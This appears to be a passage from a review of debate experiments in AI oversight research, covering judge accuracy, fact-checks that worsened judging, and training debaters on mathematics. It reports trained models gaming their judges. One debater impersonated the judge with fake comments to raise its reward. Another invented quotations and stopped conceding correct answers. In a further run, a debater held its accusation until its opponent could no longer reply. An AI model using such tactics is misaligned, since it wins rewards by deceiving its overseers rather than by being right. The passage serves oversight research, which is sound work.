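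The judges also treated B's objections differently. Elasky and colleagues checked transcripts of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that gained from debate showed these signs in at least 91% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge showed them in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise what each side had said. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of a better B from that of a more careful judge.

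B's opening statement produced the whole gain. In the successful pairs, judges who also saw the later speeches reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. That statement resembles B's single accusation in the 2023 protocol, except that B didn't have to name a step and the judge read everything. Replacing the opponent with a second independent consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming tasks.

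Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong solution is the error that matters most for training because it rewards A for bluffing.

The results above concern debaters of a fixed strength. Engels and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger relative to its overseer. They compared debate with three other games: the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to predict who will win. At a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

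### Fact-checks that made judges worse

In a small experiment from 2026, giving judges a way to check the debaters' claims made the judges less accurate.

The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and prepared 106 questions about them, each requiring several facts to answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized language model, debated every question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge couldn't see the description, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular claim. This fact-checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

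| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which covers 39. A judge with an error rate as high as about 7% could still make no errors in 39 debates.

The two judges tended to fail in different ways. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, it asked about a correct claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker answered that the claim was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge then trusted the honest debater less. When the smaller judge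 failed, it had usually asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and the fact-checker's confirmation made the dishonest case look stronger.

Doubly-efficient debate also gives the judge very few checks, but B chooses which step to check, and A loses if that step is wrong. In the experiment, the judge chose what to check, and hardly any single claim could settle the question. A few checks are enough only if someone who knows where the error is chooses them and the debate has a rule for what each answer means.

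### Training two debaters on mathematics

Debate is meant to train A to give better answers, so a direct test has to train A. Kenton and colleagues did this with competition-style mathematics problems. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played the debaters, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The debaters began slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues measured A's progress with an answer key but did not train the debaters on it.

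| What determined A's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads A's solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads A's solution and B's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost without an answer key. The two-point difference is less certain than the published probability of 99.9% implies, because Kenton and colleagues treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

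The results after the peak are more important. Without B, A's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or B, and nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With B, A didn't develop this trick and its accuracy stayed near the peak. This stability would be valuable to developers who have no answer key, because they can't tell when to stop training.

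B didn't become honest, though. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for convincing the judge that A was wrong. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out steps that A had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. In early runs without a word limit, B wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and concluded that, without such limits, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge. The limit also prevents B from explaining a subtle error properly.

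They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. B began to invent quotations from A's solution and write accusations in capital letters. Letting A reply made the judge more reliable and made A almost as accurate as it was with the normal judge.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed A to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and A's accuracy rose to about the same peak as before. They acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to train away than a goal a model has learned.

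A second team had less success keeping the judge reliable. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. A's accuracy rose above the level reached without an opponent. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject correct solutions much more often. B had learned to agree with A at first, then denounce the solution in its last turn, when A could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, this shift in the judge's decisions was slower and less extreme.

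The second team blamed B's speaking last and a reward that gave B no reason to be honest. B had both advantages in Kenton's main experiment too, but there it also had a strict word limit. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. The second team ran one random seed per setting, so its results show what can go wrong but not how often.

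### Does debater B need training?

In Kenton's early runs, having a fixed B was no better than having no B, but Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a fixed B was enough.

Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question. A weaker model judged the results. Selecting the best-scoring of several solutions approximates training A to win, and selecting the most damaging critique does the same for B.

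On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made A more likely to win but less likely to be right. A single critique, not selected for strength, removed this effect. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques did not detectably change A's accuracy on any of the three question types.

A reply from A helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the formal proofs, where letting A think for longer worked better than debate.

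These results may not conflict with Kenton's. Choosing the best of ten solutions can only turn up behavior the model already shows fairly often. Longer training might produce a trick that the model almost never used before, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed B might be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger B may start to matter only once A has learned to exploit the fixed one. Arcadia Alignment's estimates become noisier as selection grows stricter, so they could miss a small benefit.

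### A trial of prover-estimator debate

All the experiments above use one continuous exchange of arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried something closer to the theory by training language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. The models debated answers to QuALITY questions, and a stronger language model judged the last subclaim.

They followed the advice to update B more often than A, making five updates to B for each update to A. They did most of the training with a 1-billion-parameter model and also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion.

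B hardly improved, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. In the sample debate that Guan and Hou print, its probabilities were close to 50% even though it had the whole text. A's rewards stayed near or below zero. A also struggled to split claims sensibly, and its subclaims sometimes had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou's data are too weak to support their conclusion that the failure wasn't merely a matter of scale and came from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. By a standard measure, A barely changed from its starting point during training, and they write that a frozen A would probably have behaved much the same. The experiment therefore can't show where a successful run would lead. They also list the small models and shallow debates among their limitations. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete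 120 rounds of training.

The rewards also differed from those in the theory. Guan and Hou trained B to match the stronger model's verdict on each subclaim, whereas the theory uses zero-sum payoffs and a single final verdict. Their version should have been easier for B to learn, so its failure to improve suggests that small models have difficulty assigning probabilities to loosely worded claims about a long text.

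### How closely the experiments match the theorem

The 2023 theorem assumes that debater A writes out a complete argument in steps, that the judge can check any one of them, and that the honest debater follows the prescribed strategy.

| Experiment | Argument split into steps? | What the judge lacked | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story debates, 2022–2024 | no | the story | people or prompted models; trained models in the last study |
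| Carro and colleagues | no | expert knowledge | prompted models |
| Elasky and colleagues | no | skill | prompted models |
| Fictional continents | no | the description, and skill for the smaller judge | prompted models |
| Kenton and colleagues | no | skill | trained until progress levelled off |
| Arcadia Alignment | no | skill | best of several attempts |
| Guan and Hou | yes, but often incoherently | little, since a strong model gave the verdicts | trained, but A barely changed |

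The continuous format was sometimes a deliberate choice. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic described a design in which the judge evaluates the whole exchange instead of a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take enormous effort to settle and others might be impossible. Doubly-efficient debate limits that effort by having the judge evaluate only a single step, so experiments in the continuous format can't measure its main benefit.

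The judge in the theorem has the necessary information and skill but lacks time. Story debates come fairly close to this, because the judges could understand any passage the debaters showed them. A weak model judging difficult mathematics matches the theorem less well, since it may be unable to recognise an error even after B points to it.

Kenton's judge also had a different task from the judge in the theorem. It had to decide whether A's final answer was correct, so A was supposed to win if the answer was correct, even if a step was false. Under the 2023 protocol, finding a real error would be enough for B to win, but Kenton's judge might still have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer was wrong.

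Only two of the model experiments from 2026 trained both debaters long enough to change how they debated, and both used mathematics. Kenton's debaters had probably reached a local equilibrium, though perhaps not a global one. In the second team's runs, debater B's tactics were still changing the judge's verdicts.

None of these experiments was likely to reveal obfuscated arguments. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, and B can read all the steps. In programming, B can often prove its point with one input that makes the program fail. Guan and Hou designed their protocol to prevent obfuscation, but they didn't build a test with hidden flaws or measure whether any appeared.

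In one of their additional experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train B to say whether A's answer was right, and B learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded B for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been noisy or resistant to changing its verdict. Obfuscation could also cause this pattern, since B could correctly classify an answer as wrong but be unable to find the error. Experimenters could test these explanations by checking whether B identified the real error in its unsuccessful critiques.

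### Why judge accuracy doesn't settle the matter

The theorem guarantees a result only if certain conditions hold, so a judge's mistakes show that some condition failed, not that the theorem is wrong. In Carro's experiment, people reached the right verdict in about 58% of debates. The honest debater may have needed more than the 300 words each side had to prove its case, or may have argued badly. The judges may also have been unable to follow a good argument. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

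High accuracy doesn't confirm the theorem either. The larger judge in the fictional-continents experiment was right in 98% of debates without checking any facts. It must have relied on how convincing each side sounded, and in those debates the honest side sounded more convincing. But the liars were ordinary models following a prompt, while the theorem covers even the strongest possible opponents. With training, the liars might have sounded as convincing as the honest side.

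A judge's accuracy also doesn't determine what A learns. In the second team's experiment, A's answers kept improving while the judge's verdicts got worse. Suppose a judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 5% of false ones. A still wins twice as often by being right, so training pushes A towards correct answers. Conversely, a judge may be right about 95% of A's current solutions, but if the other 5% are false solutions that the judge accepts and A can learn to produce more of them, training will make A worse.
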